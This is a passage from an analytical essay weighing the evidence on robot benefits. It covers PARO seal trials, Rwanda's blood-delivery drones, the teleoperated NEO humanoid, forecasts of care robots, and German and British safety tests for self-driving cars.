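| Talking while engaged with the seal | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral mood | No significant difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation, from video | No significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation, from staff questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

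PARO looks like a modest success compared with usual care, but its only clear advantage over a soft toy of the same shape and weight is that residents looked at it and talked more.

For pleasure, the working PARO seal did significantly better than usual care, and the switched-off seal did not. But the direct comparison between the two seals gave a difference of 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.74. Because that interval includes zero, the trial does not show that the electronics made residents happier, though the working seal may have a small advantage that the trial was unable to detect.

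In the first week, the working seal gave residents noticeably more pleasure than the toy (*d* = 0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of lasting benefit. A one-week trial would have greatly overstated PARO's benefit. In weeks one and five, residents with the working seal also showed more anger than those in usual care, though this came from a small group. Possible causes seen in the videos included an interrupted activity and the removal of the seal.

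The questionnaire is the weakest part of the trial. Many staff did not complete it, and Moyle and colleagues report changes in its scores for only 209 residents. They conclude that a soft toy may be enough where money is short, and that homes should use PARO when staff are busy rather than to replace them. That seems right if the aim is to calm people. A home that mainly wants residents to look up and talk has a better reason to buy the robot, since many residents in the trial otherwise spent the afternoon sitting, wandering or asleep.

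Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*, calculated costs for the same trial. Per resident, the working seal cost $50.47 more than usual care and the switched-off seal $37.26 more. The cost per point of agitation averted on the questionnaire was $13.01 for the working seal and $12.85 for the switched-off seal, so they judged the switched-off seal marginally better value.

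A buyer already considering the toy needs to know what the electronics add. The published ratios imply that agitation fell by about 3.9 points with the robot and 2.9 with the toy, so the robot's additional reduction of about one point cost an extra $13.21. On those figures, anyone who thinks the toy is worth its price should think the same of the robot. However, agitation did not differ significantly between the groups, so the reductions may be due to chance, and the 16-cent difference in value is no reason to prefer the toy.

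The cost per resident is also low only because residents share the seal. Griffith University, where Moyle works, gives PARO's price as about $8,500, all of which would be spent on one resident if she kept the seal in her room. Even if the whole $50.47 per resident went towards buying a shared seal, nearly 170 residents would have to complete a ten-week course to cover the price.

A soft toy may not be the best alternative either. *Improving the quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Romeo, Zala and colleagues, 2018) evaluated WHELD, a care-home programme that uses no robots, among residents with clinically significant agitation. Agitation fell and quality of life improved. Health and social care cost £2,103 more on average for residents who received the usual treatment, which offset the cost of the programme. The confidence interval ran from −£13 to £4,219, so the saving is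 uncertain. None of the groups in the PARO trial received WHELD, so that trial cannot show whether a manager should choose PARO or WHELD.

### What the pooled trials compare

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, pools four PARO trials that measured agitation in a total of 484 people. The average effect was 0.32 in the robot's favour, but the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would fall, ran from −0.26 to 0.89. A home that introduces PARO could therefore see a large improvement, none, or a slight deterioration.

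An older meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues was more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews from December 2025, reports that the meta-analysis found significant improvements in agitation (0.38), positive mood (0.43) and social interaction (0.49), but not in anxiety, depression or quality of life. The meta-analysis covered lifelike baby dolls as well as robots, so it is weak evidence of what the robotics contribute.

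The comparators vary just as much. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, includes trials that compared PARO with reading, ordinary care, a resident dog, and a choice of crafts, films or bingo. Each comparison is sensible, but a buyer can't tell from an average across them whether PARO is better than their own alternative. For a home that already runs a good bingo afternoon, the trial that included bingo is more relevant than the average.

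Average results also don't show who benefits. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis in which people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended restricting the robot to people with low to moderate agitation, which is a problem for homes that want PARO for their most agitated residents. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* found seven studies of robots that examined quality of life, two of which reported a significant improvement. In another trial, quality of life fell significantly in the group with PARO.

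Newer trials do not always have a better comparator. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) assigned six Japanese group homes, with 85 participants, to use the robot seal either once or three times a week for a month. Carers reported a significantly lower burden with three sessions a week, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not significant. Because every home had the robot, the trial can help homes decide how often to use PARO, but not whether to buy it instead of a toy.

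### Companion robots

Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for old people who live alone. New York State's Office for the Aging, which distributes it, announced in 2023 that loneliness had fallen by 95% among users. There was no control group, so the fall may have had other causes. People often accept help when they are at their loneliest, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway. They may also benefit from the agency's attention. A fair trial would give some applicants ElliQ and others a weekly phone call from a volunteer, at similar cost.

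Robotic pets have slightly better evidence. The *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* meta-analysis includes a small controlled trial by Robinson and colleagues that compared PARO with activities care homes actually offer. In the trial, 17 people had sessions with PARO and 17 had crafts, films or bingo. Loneliness and depression fell slightly with the robot, but there was no main effect on quality of life.

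Laban, Spitale and colleagues (2025) describe two further studies in *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing*. Fogelson and colleagues compared people with dementia before and after they spent time with a robotic cat or dog, and found less loneliness and depression afterwards. Jeong and colleagues compared a robot that acted as a companion at home with one that acted as a coach, and found that the companion did more for people's wellbeing. This second comparison can help a designer choose a role for the robot, but it cannot show that people need a robot, because both options were robots.

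Talking to a robot through a screen may be enough. Laban and colleagues report that people who talked to the robot Pepper over a video link during the pandemic felt better, and that recent experiments found no significant differences between meeting a robot in person and meeting it through a screen. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal, and some older studies found that a physical body mattered. Still, Laban and colleagues, who build and study such robots, think it is currently too expensive to put one in everyone's home. They also report that some participants missed the robot and felt sad when a study ended, which belongs in *H* even when the robot has helped.

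### Blood by drone or by road

Rwanda began delivering blood by drone in 2016. The existing alternative was for hospital staff to drive to a regional blood bank and back over hilly and often unpaved roads. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care*, a hospital calls or texts its order to a port run by the company Zipline, where staff pack the blood into a drone and launch it in under ten minutes. The drone drops the package at the hospital and flies back.

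Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) studied 12,733 of these orders, delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use* reports that a drone delivery took 49.6 minutes on average, including preparation. Road deliveries were not timed, but the median was 120 minutes by the blood service's estimates and 139 by Google Maps estimates. Drones were on average 79 minutes faster than the blood service's estimates and 98 minutes faster than those from Google Maps. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on distance and road quality. The number of blood units that expired fell by 67% after a year.

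Faster delivery matters to patients only if they were dying or suffering for lack of blood. Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues tested this in *Last-mile Delivery in Health Care*. Because hospitals joined the scheme at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at hospitals that had just joined with the change over the same months at hospitals that had not. This removes any trend common to all the hospitals, such as better training of midwives across the country. The sample had 39 public hospitals, 29 of which had adopted drones by June 2020.

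In-hospital death rates fell by 51% for postpartum haemorrhage (severe bleeding after childbirth) and by 30% for trauma, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Hospitals also kept 63% less red blood cell stock and wasted 40% less. Nisingizwe's study found a larger reduction in waste, but it compared months before and after the drones were introduced, while this one compared hospitals with and without them. The two studies also covered different facilities and periods.

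The absolute numbers are smaller than a reader might expect from the percentages. Before drones, an average hospital had 0.09 deaths a month from postpartum haemorrhage, and drones reduced this by 0.05. Across 29 hospitals, that is about 17 fewer deaths a year, with a wide margin of error. For trauma, the estimated fall of 0.24 deaths per hospital per month would mean more than 80 fewer deaths a year. But trauma admissions may have fallen too, so the 30% fall in the death rate is the safer figure.

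As a check, Jeon and colleagues looked at three conditions for which faster blood deliveries should make little difference. Death rates from HIV/AIDS, acute respiratory infection, and diarrhoea with dehydration did not change significantly. The respiratory result is reassuring because it is precise enough to rule out a large fall, but the diarrhoea estimate is so imprecise that the death rate could have halved undetected.

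Survival improved most at the hospitals nearest the drone ports. In the quarter of hospitals with the longest flights, the study found no clear effect on deaths from haemorrhage or trauma, although the farthest hospitals reduced waste the most. A health ministry that wanted to save more lives might therefore do better to add a port than to sign up more hospitals far from existing ports.

A weaker study reached a similar headline figure. *Effectiveness of zipline’s drones’ delivery service in improving postpartum hemorrhage (PPH) management* compares 13 rural hospitals in the 12 months before drones arrived and the 12 months after, and reports 46% fewer deaths from haemorrhage. It has no control group, so this figure would include the effect of any other improvement in maternity care over those two years. It also reports that the likelihood of death fell 11.5-fold, which is hard to reconcile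 with a 46% fall in deaths unless the number of cases rose several-fold.

### Roads, vans and other uses of the money

A government could also have sped up deliveries by paving the road. *Leapfrogging for Last-mile Delivery in Health Care* (Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the Rwandan study, compares drones with paving. Paved roads also reduced hospital deaths, but did not change how hospitals managed their blood. Where roads had improved before the drones came, deaths from postpartum haemorrhage fell by only a quarter as much as in hospitals that had drones alone. Drones therefore bring less benefit where the alternative is already good. The comparison also somewhat understates the value of roads, which carry patients, teachers and crops as well as blood.

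The case for drones is much weaker in a city with good roads. *5G intelligent airport platform for UAV blood transport in Shenzhen China* (2026) gives a median delivery time of 17.9 minutes by drone, against 44.7 by road off-peak and 60.3 at peak hours. Renting the 18 drone routes cost 2.7 million yuan a year, while the vans, their staff and their running costs came to about 1.27 million. Drones therefore cost more than twice as much to save 27 to 42 minutes, which is worth paying for when a patient is bleeding but probably not for routine stock. In Malaysia, *Drone versus ambulance for blood products transportation* reports almost equal costs for a trip between two hospitals, at $319 by drone and $308 by ambulance.

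Ghana's government has been debating whether drones are the best way to meet its medical supply needs. WeeTracker's *Zipline’s African Drone Network Finds Gains Beyond Delivering Medical Supplies* (2026) describes an audit, cited by the health minister, which found that only 12% of the areas served were hard to reach and only 4% of deliveries were emergencies. The chairman of parliament's health committee said that the real problem was a shortage of blood donors, not transport. If he is right, faster drones would deliver the same limited supply of blood sooner but would not increase it. Zipline replies that its service is among the most cost-effective ever studied, and new research links it to a 22% fall in hospital deaths from severe malnutrition among Rwandan children.

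GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, applies an even stricter test, comparing a project with whatever else the money could do. By this test, a drone can be much better than a van and still be a worse use of a health budget than, say, more vaccines. *Zipline — Desk-Based Scoping of Drones to Increase Vaccination Coverage* (2025) reports that in a 2023 internal review, GiveWell was generally sceptical that many health drone projects would meet its standard. It concluded that drones could be cost-effective where life-threatening conditions are common, few people receive treatment, and the last stretch of delivery is a significant reason they don't. GiveWell gave Zipline $54,620 to look for such places.

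### Why the robot has to be autonomous

A machine can be better than the alternatives without needing to be autonomous. The natural way to judge the value of autonomy is to compare the autonomous machine with the same machine under a person's control, and the result depends on which benefit the builder has in mind.

Remote operation may be enough to keep people away from danger. An operator who steers a demining machine from a safe distance is as safe as one who watches it steer itself. A hoist or a lifting device that the carer controls is enough to prevent back injuries. Saving people's time requires autonomy, because a remote operator still has to work. AIREC, the humanoid that lifted a dummy, would therefore need autonomy to relieve a shortage of carers but not to prevent back injuries.

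Adjustable autonomy is an intermediate arrangement in which the robot does the routine parts of a task by itself and a person takes over, or approves the next step, when something difficult comes up. If a robot needs a person's attention for a fraction *f* of its working time, one operator can look after at most 1/*f* robots. Full remote operation means *f* = 1. At *f* = 0.1 the limit is ten robots, though in practice it would be lower because two robots may need help at once. A builder who promises to reduce staffing should state *f* and how they measured it.

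At the scale Nisingizwe studied, most of the benefit of Rwanda's delivery drones came from flying rather than from autonomy. If each of the 12,733 orders had needed a remote pilot for the flight out and back, about 80 minutes, the piloting would have taken some 17,000 hours over nearly three years. That is roughly the work of four full-time pilots, plus others to cover nights and busy periods. Rwanda could probably have found enough pilots, though the radio link would also have had to hold over the hills. Autonomy matters more now that Zipline has made over two million deliveries in six countries, the total given in *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* (2026).

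The comparison should also count the work of people who support the robot, such as the port staff who pack and launch each drone order. Even so, the drone scheme saves labour. A Rwandan blood official quoted in allAfrica's *How Rwanda Turned Drones Into a Development Tool* says that health workers saved an average of 3.1 hours per delivery, far more than the ten minutes of packing.

Some of PARO's measured effect could come from the helpers. According to Moyle and colleagues, all previous studies used a person to encourage residents to engage with the seal, which makes it hard to tell whether the seal or the person helped. A fair comparison for those studies would be the same person with a soft toy. Their own trial left residents alone with the seal, but somebody still had to bring it and take it away. If that took five minutes per session, a home with 20 users each having three sessions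 a week would spend five hours a week on it. A soft toy would take just as long, so this doesn't favour either, but it weakens any claim that the robot saves work.

The switched-off seal is also the cleanest available test of autonomy in a social robot, because it had the same body as PARO but could not sense or act. Autonomy led people to look and talk more, but had no detectable effect on their agitation.

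### Two rules for choosing the task

People value some activities for more than their results, so comparing outcomes is not enough. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) distinguish goal-directed activities, which people do for some further result, from practice-oriented ones, which they do largely for their own sake. Surgery is mainly goal-directed, since its purpose is the patient's recovery. Spending an evening with friends is practice-oriented, and a machine that delivered the same information and drinks more efficiently would not provide what people value in it. They hold that a robot may take over the goal-directed part of care, as long as it does not take over the part that is valuable in itself.

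Their test case is lifting a patient. At its simplest, this means moving someone safely from a bed to a wheelchair at a suitable speed and angle, which a robot could do. In a more detailed description, a vulnerable patient also learns to trust her carer during the lift, which may later make her more honest about her symptoms and readier to take her medicine. So a robot could provide the force while the carer stays, talks and watches the patient's face. This also favours a device that the carer controls over a robot that works alone.

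However, the description of an activity depends on who gives it. A manager who wants to save on staff will describe lifting a patient as transport, and a carer who fears for her job may describe it as part of a relationship. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that most activities have both kinds of purpose, and want designers to identify both. The patient seems the best person to ask. One who has just moved into a home may want to be lifted by someone familiar every time, while another may be glad not to need a stranger to do it. Driving to a blood bank, by contrast, is almost purely goal-directed, and nobody in Rwanda seems to have regretted giving it up.

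The distinction also helps in choosing what to measure. Comparing results, costs and side effects is enough for a goal-directed task, but a study of a practice-oriented task that measures only results will leave out much of what the robot might displace.

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, proposes a stricter rule for social robots. Her non-replacement principle allows them to do only what humans should do but cannot. It excludes a robot that chats with residents so that staff can do paperwork, if the staff could have chatted with them instead.

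PARO, the robotic seal, is a good test of this criterion. Moyle's advice to use it when staff are occupied appears to fit, since somebody should comfort a distressed resident and at that moment nobody can. But "cannot" could mean either of two things. Very few care robots would pass if it means that no human being could do the task. If it means only that this home has too few carers on the afternoon shift, an employer could make almost any robot acceptable by hiring fewer people. A workable version might depend on whether the home could provide a person within its budget and within a stated time, with a review when either changes.

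The two rules can conflict, for example when an old man has no visitors and would like someone to talk to in the evenings. The first rule favors leaving conversation to people, because it is practice-oriented. Seibt's rule might allow a robot if nobody can come, leaving aside whether the robot would deceive him. The first rule protects the value of human company, which is a good reason to look hard for a volunteer but a much weaker reason to leave him with nobody if the search fails.

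Both rules mainly compare robots with people, so other alternatives to the robot still need to be considered. PARO might pass Seibt's test because no carer can take the place of a small animal in a resident's lap, but a soft toy could pass for the same reason and costs less.

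## Judging promised benefits before the robot exists

PARO and Rwanda's drones were already in use when researchers measured their effects. Anyone who funds a robot still in development, or orders one that has not shipped, has to rely on a forecast of its benefits. The first estimates of lives saved by self-driving cars were also forecasts of this kind.

Waiting for better information about a technology makes it harder to act on that information. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers have formed habits, and change is slow and expensive. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) describes this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, as a knowledge problem early on and a power problem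 later. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), van Wynsberghe points out that an ethicist who evaluates a care robot late in its development may achieve only small tweaks, whereas an earlier evaluation could change the whole interface or the robot's level of autonomy.

One common response is to keep the technology flexible, so that people can correct it as problems appear. De Jong doubts that this is enough. Designers have to foresee the problems to know which parts to leave adjustable, and in practice flexibility often means only a periodic review. Software updates make a robot easier to correct than most machines, but they cannot change its hardware, such as where a camera is mounted or how long an arm is.

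### Three checks on a promise

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, offer a way to examine a forecast before there are any results. They observe that a typical promise about a new technology makes three claims: the device will work, people will use it as its developers imagine, and the result will be good. They call these feasibility, usability and desirability, and each needs a different kind of check.

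One example is a chip for testing sperm at home, which the University of Twente announced in 2010. The chip counts sperm cells by detecting the brief change in electrical resistance as each one passes under a pair of electrodes. According to the announcement, the chip would spare men an awkward visit to a clinic and make diagnosis more reliable, and it might save insurers money.

Lucivero and colleagues recommend checking feasibility by asking who is making the claim, to whom, and what they hope to gain. Scientists who need funding have reasons to sound confident in public, but they are franker in the laboratory about what does not work yet. The chip's developers, for instance, did not consider it accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give a result from a single measurement.

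The usability check involves writing out the imagined use in detail, including how a man gets the chip, how many times he must test himself, and what the gynaecologist does when he brings it in. Gynaecologists, nurses and patients then say which steps are unrealistic. If a man has to test himself repeatedly for a month and still wait for the doctor's verdict, the device is much less convenient than the announcement implied.

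Judging desirability requires finding out what "good" means to each group. Patients might want the chip so they can avoid the clinic, while doctors might insist on controlling the quality of the test. Lucivero and colleagues add that values can change along with technology, as when mobile phones altered people's expectations of privacy and availability. They think forecasters usually speculate too much about what a device will do and too little about how people will come to judge it.

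Nobody can yet know whether a claim about a future robot is true, so Lucivero and colleagues assess whether it is plausible, meaning that it convinces a particular audience. The weakness of these checks is that hype can also convince an audience. They respond by widening the audience to include people with different expertise, which should expose many bad forecasts but does not give a buyer the probability that the robot will work.

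### A household robot on pre-order

NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from the American company 1X, is a good test case for the checks. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. The Robot Report describes the promised robot as a personal housekeeper that folds laundry, organises shelves and tidies up. NEO should do fewer things from the first day: open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. Anyone who orders it for the housekeeping is therefore paying partly for future software.

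Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores* (Merritt, 2025) reports that it did none of its tasks autonomously; a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Stern said it took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo*, 2025). It also took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes (DroneXL, 2025).

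Because a person was steering NEO, the test showed that its arms and hands could do these chores, though slowly, but could not show that its software would ever do them alone. In the terms used earlier for adjustable autonomy, *f*, the share of working time that needed a human, was 1.

That test is more than a year old, which is a long time in robotics. 1X has since announced that NEO is starting to learn on its own, using a model that generates actions for unfamiliar situations, but a press release aimed at customers is weak evidence. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands with touch sensing and force control, but says that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. According to OODA Loop, 1X has not specified which functions will work without a person at launch. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how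 often a human steps in during a week in an ordinary home.

The imagined routine is awkward to use when NEO doesn't know a chore, because the owner has to schedule a remote operator. Someone who finishes dinner at seven and has an operator booked for ten the next morning will probably load the dishwasher herself. If NEO saved a household ten hours of chores a month, the subscription would cost about $50 for each hour saved. Even a slow robot that takes an hour to do the laundry saves the owner time if she doesn't have to watch it.

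Some evidence suggests that older people would want this kind of help. The Robot Report mentions a Georgia Tech study in which they preferred a robot's help for household chores but not for dressing or bathing. It also reports that resistance to robot care disappeared in European studies when the alternative was moving into a care facility. These are stated preferences, and people who say they would use a robot may not use it once they have one.

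The value of the result depends largely on privacy. An operator may see inside the home through NEO's cameras while controlling the robot. 1X promises zones that the robot will not enter, blurred faces, and controls over when the operator can connect and what he can do. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledges in eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* that the arrangement is "not for everyone". He also told Stern that the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. The first buyers would therefore give up the most privacy for the least capable robot, and their data would improve it for later buyers.

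Opinions about this may change. Owners might come to see the operator much as they see a cleaner with a key, or guests might start to expect a warning before they visit. A disabled person who could keep living at home because of NEO might find the loss of privacy well worth it. For now, NEO's benefits as a remotely operated helper can reasonably justify it for some people, but its benefits as an autonomous housekeeper are still only predicted.

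### Multiplying out the promise

Each check can turn into a number, and the numbers multiply. Suppose a care home expects a robot to save 1,000 hours of care a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) There is a 0.5 chance that the robot can do the task and, if it can, a 0.4 chance that it stays in use. The home should then expect

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 hours

The robot must succeed at both steps. The Hug, a transfer robot, reached the ward of a Japanese nursing home but failed at the second step, and the home put it in a closet within days.

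The 200 hours do not yet account for the time staff spend on the robot. In scilog, an online magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, a researcher on a Viennese care-robot project warns that people underestimate the effort of introducing and maintaining such machines, and that frequent software updates can move work to the IT department instead of saving it. Suppose installation and training take 100 hours whether or not the robot succeeds, and looking after it takes another 150 hours a year if it stays in use. The expected staff time is then 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 130 hours. Subtracting this from the 200 hours leaves 70 of the promised 1,000.

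The 70 hours is an average of two possible outcomes, a 0.8 chance of losing 100 hours and a 0.2 chance of gaining 750, so it is worth finding out more before committing. If the home could learn from another home's trial whether the robot can do the task, and bought the robot only if it can, the expected gain would rise from 70 hours to 120.

Slightly optimistic estimates also compound when multiplied. A salesman who puts the two chances at 0.7 and 0.6 would promise 420 hours before subtracting staff time, more than twice as many, though neither estimate would look outrageous.

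### How earlier forecasts turned out

Van Wynsberghe opens her paper with a forecast from the International Federation of Robotics that about 35 million service robots would be "at work by 2018". On the next page she uses the same number for a different claim, about personal service robots in use "between the years 2014 and 2018". The federation's statistics also count sales, and a robot sold in 2015 may no longer have been in use by 2018.

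If the forecast of 35 million means total sales of personal and domestic robots from 2015 to 2018, it was ambitious but not absurd. Sales rose from 4.7 million in 2014 to 5.4 million in 2015, an increase that Robohub puts at 16%. To reach the forecast total, they would have had to grow by about a third in each of the next three years. Before that period ended, IFR (2016) published a new forecast of 42 million for 2016 to 2019. When a new forecast comes out every year, few people check the old ones.

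The kinds of robots the federation counted matter more than the accuracy of its total. Van Wynsberghe infers from the figure of 35 million that robots will soon greet people in shops and read bedtime stories to their children. But floor cleaners, lawn mowers and "edutainment" robots dominated the market, according to IFR's *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019*. Some 30 million of the household robots in that forecast were floor cleaners. The federation described floor cleaner sales as rising from 3.6 million in 2015 to around 30 million in 2016–2019, but the second figure covers four years, so average yearly sales would only have roughly doubled.

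Care robots made up a small part of these totals. Van Wynsberghe reports that sales of assistive robots for elderly and disabled people rose by 542% in 2014, but without the number sold, a reader cannot tell whether this meant many robots or only a few thousand. Robohub reports that the federation's four-year forecast for professional robots included 14,750 medical robots and exoskeletons. That is under 5% of the total and less than half the number of field robots, most of which are milking robots.

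Forecasts of a general-purpose care robot have done worse. In the mid-1990s Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots, urged research teams around the world to build an "Elderly Care Giver" that could help with all kinds of everyday needs. When The Robot Report followed up on the idea, most of the available machines had a single purpose and were not for home use. None came from the companies Engelberger had named. Honda and Toyota were demonstrating walking research robots, but the only robots either had for sale were Honda's lawn mowers. Johnson & Johnson had discontinued its stair-climbing wheelchair.

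Robots have remained marginal in elder care ever since. Engelberger's promise failed mostly because the robot wasn't feasible. Developers never produced one for people to accept or reject, so reluctant users and ethical objections are probably not the main reason. The federation's forecasters had an easier job because they were extrapolating sales of a cheap device that already cleaned floors.

### What makers of humanoids promised and delivered

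Humanoid robots are a new attempt at Engelberger's general-purpose machine, with much better AI. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 so far that year, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 in all of 2025.

Not all the humanoids sold do the work that their makers use to justify them. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) gives Zhou's estimate that the number of working humanoids is in the low thousands, and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Entertaining visitors is a benefit, but it does not relieve a shortage of carers.

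Humanoid robots were supposed to be used in warehouses first. Agility Robotics, which according to Nexithon has the longest commercial record in humanoids, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. In the first half of that year, it sold no robots and had revenue of $174,362. It had commitments for nine facilities, but customers had confirmed only one deployment, and its main customer had three robots. A related party has ordered 1,000 robots, worth $300 million, which ship in 2027. The low revenue shows how little customers were paying for the robots' work, though it does not prove that the robots work badly, since companies often run trials at a loss.

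The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, "subject to successful trials" (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). These terms are sensible for buying an unproven robot, but they mean GXO could keep to the plan without ever using more than a handful.

Delivery dates for home robots have slipped to the end of the promised period or beyond it. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it said the first robots would ship to homes in 2026. By May 2026 its California factory was in production, and the company planned the first private deliveries by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Tesla reported in October that it had begun building its first production-quality Optimus robots, and HumanoidMegaHub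 now expects them to ship in 2027. Tuesday Labs, a New York company, is taking $200 deposits for a two-legged home robot that still needs a major hardware redesign and that it hopes to deliver in 2028 or later, as *Media Monitor* (2026) reports.

An example from the same roundup shows why the details of a claim matter. The Chinese company Unitree released a video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person. Unitree claims about eight hours of endurance, but the caption describes this as standing time. The video never shows whether an operator was steering the robot.

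Progress may still speed up, because better reliability can make a robot useful quite suddenly. Suppose a chore takes 50 steps and the robot must get each one right. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes the chore about 60% of the time, and someone has to stand by. At 99.9%, it finishes 95% of the time. A forecast based on the first robot would badly underestimate the second, so a buyer who rejected a humanoid in 2025 should look at new trials rather than rely on the old ones, though it is the maker's responsibility to produce them.

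### Is it too early for ethics?

If so many promises fail, working out their ethical consequences in advance may be a waste of effort. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes this objection to what he calls the "if and then" style of argument. For example, an ethicist supposes that brain–computer interfaces might become widespread, then discusses their effects on human nature as though this were certain. Nordmann thinks such debates make developers' hype more credible and distract from problems that people already have.

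The inference from 35 million service robots to robots that read bedtime stories is open to this criticism, and so are many of the claims that robots are inevitable. But van Wynsberghe's main conclusion doesn't depend on these predictions. She wants ethicists to work with designers early because society would otherwise have to deal with problems piecemeal once the robots are everywhere, as it did with smartphones. Collingridge made the same point, and it holds even if only a few of the robots are ever built.

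Others defend looking ahead more generally. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, accepts that uncertainty is a major problem and wants ethicists to overcome it with sound forecasting methods. The record of care robots suggests that this is difficult. De Jong writes that Armin Grunwald and Cynthia Selin have a more modest aim, valuing imagined futures as an aid to reflection, and that Nordmann himself accepts some speculation if it is responsible.

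De Jong proposes matching ethicists' questions to the maturity of the technology. When a robot is little more than an idea, they should examine who is promoting it, what those people assume about old age or housework, and who would live with the results. As the robot matures, they can turn to its likely effects. This seems right for most robots, though de Jong grants that a very large possible harm may deserve attention even when it is unlikely. On this approach, Nordmann's objection to speculation doesn't apply to features that have already been designed. 1X has designed NEO's cameras and its system of remote operators, so ethicists can already ask who may look through the cameras.

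The objection that it is too early to judge a robot also applies to claims about its benefits. A builder who says there is too little evidence yet to discuss how a care robot might harm its users cannot also claim that it will save thousands of hours of care, because both are predictions about the same unfinished machine.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) proposes relying less on prediction and treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He would judge the experiment by the principles that govern medical research on people: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. For a robot like NEO, this could mean starting with a few homes, getting consent from everyone who lives there, and agreeing in advance on what would end the trial. The results would replace some of the guesswork. But the trial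 can begin only once there is a robot to try, and by then its makers have settled much of the design. The approach therefore works best if they keep the first batch small and have the money to change the next one.

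## Measuring a safety benefit: self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a forecast safety benefit can be checked against results, because driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles in American cities. Governments have also begun to make this benefit a test that the cars must pass.

### The German and British tests

In June 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, published 20 rules. Under Rule 2, licensing self-driving cars is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Under Rule 3, if that balance is positive, technically unavoidable risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

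Rule 2 requires only a promise, so a forecast can satisfy it. The commission therefore also wants official monitoring and obliges makers to keep observing and improving cars they have already delivered.

Other rules limit what a car may do to reduce total harm. When a crash is unavoidable, the software must put human life before animals and property. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, and it must not offset one victim against another. The commission says that programming to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but that people who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

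These limits seem to conflict with rule 2, since a positive balance also offsets victims. If self-driving cars prevented 100 deaths a year and caused 10 that human drivers would have avoided, the balance would be positive even though the 10 people killed were not among the 100 who would otherwise have died. The rules fit together better if one considers what is known when each decision is made. When an authority licenses the cars, nobody knows who will die, and the risk to every road user may fall, whereas a car about to crash would be choosing between particular people. This defence is weaker if the cars reduce total deaths by shifting risk onto one group, such as pedestrians.

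The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets a stricter test. It requires the transport secretary to write safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without them. A car slightly better than the average driver could make roads safer and still fall short of the first standard. Even cars that met that standard could fail the second if people took them instead of the train. The Act also ties each judgement to a place and its circumstances, so a car might pass in a town and fail on a motorway.

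The test is not yet in use. The Act bars the transport secretary from authorising any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles, and the government published only a draft in June 2026. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation closed in September and the principles go to Parliament in 2027. The full framework is due in late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026). Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars Wayve supplies to Uber have private hire licences, which legally require a human.

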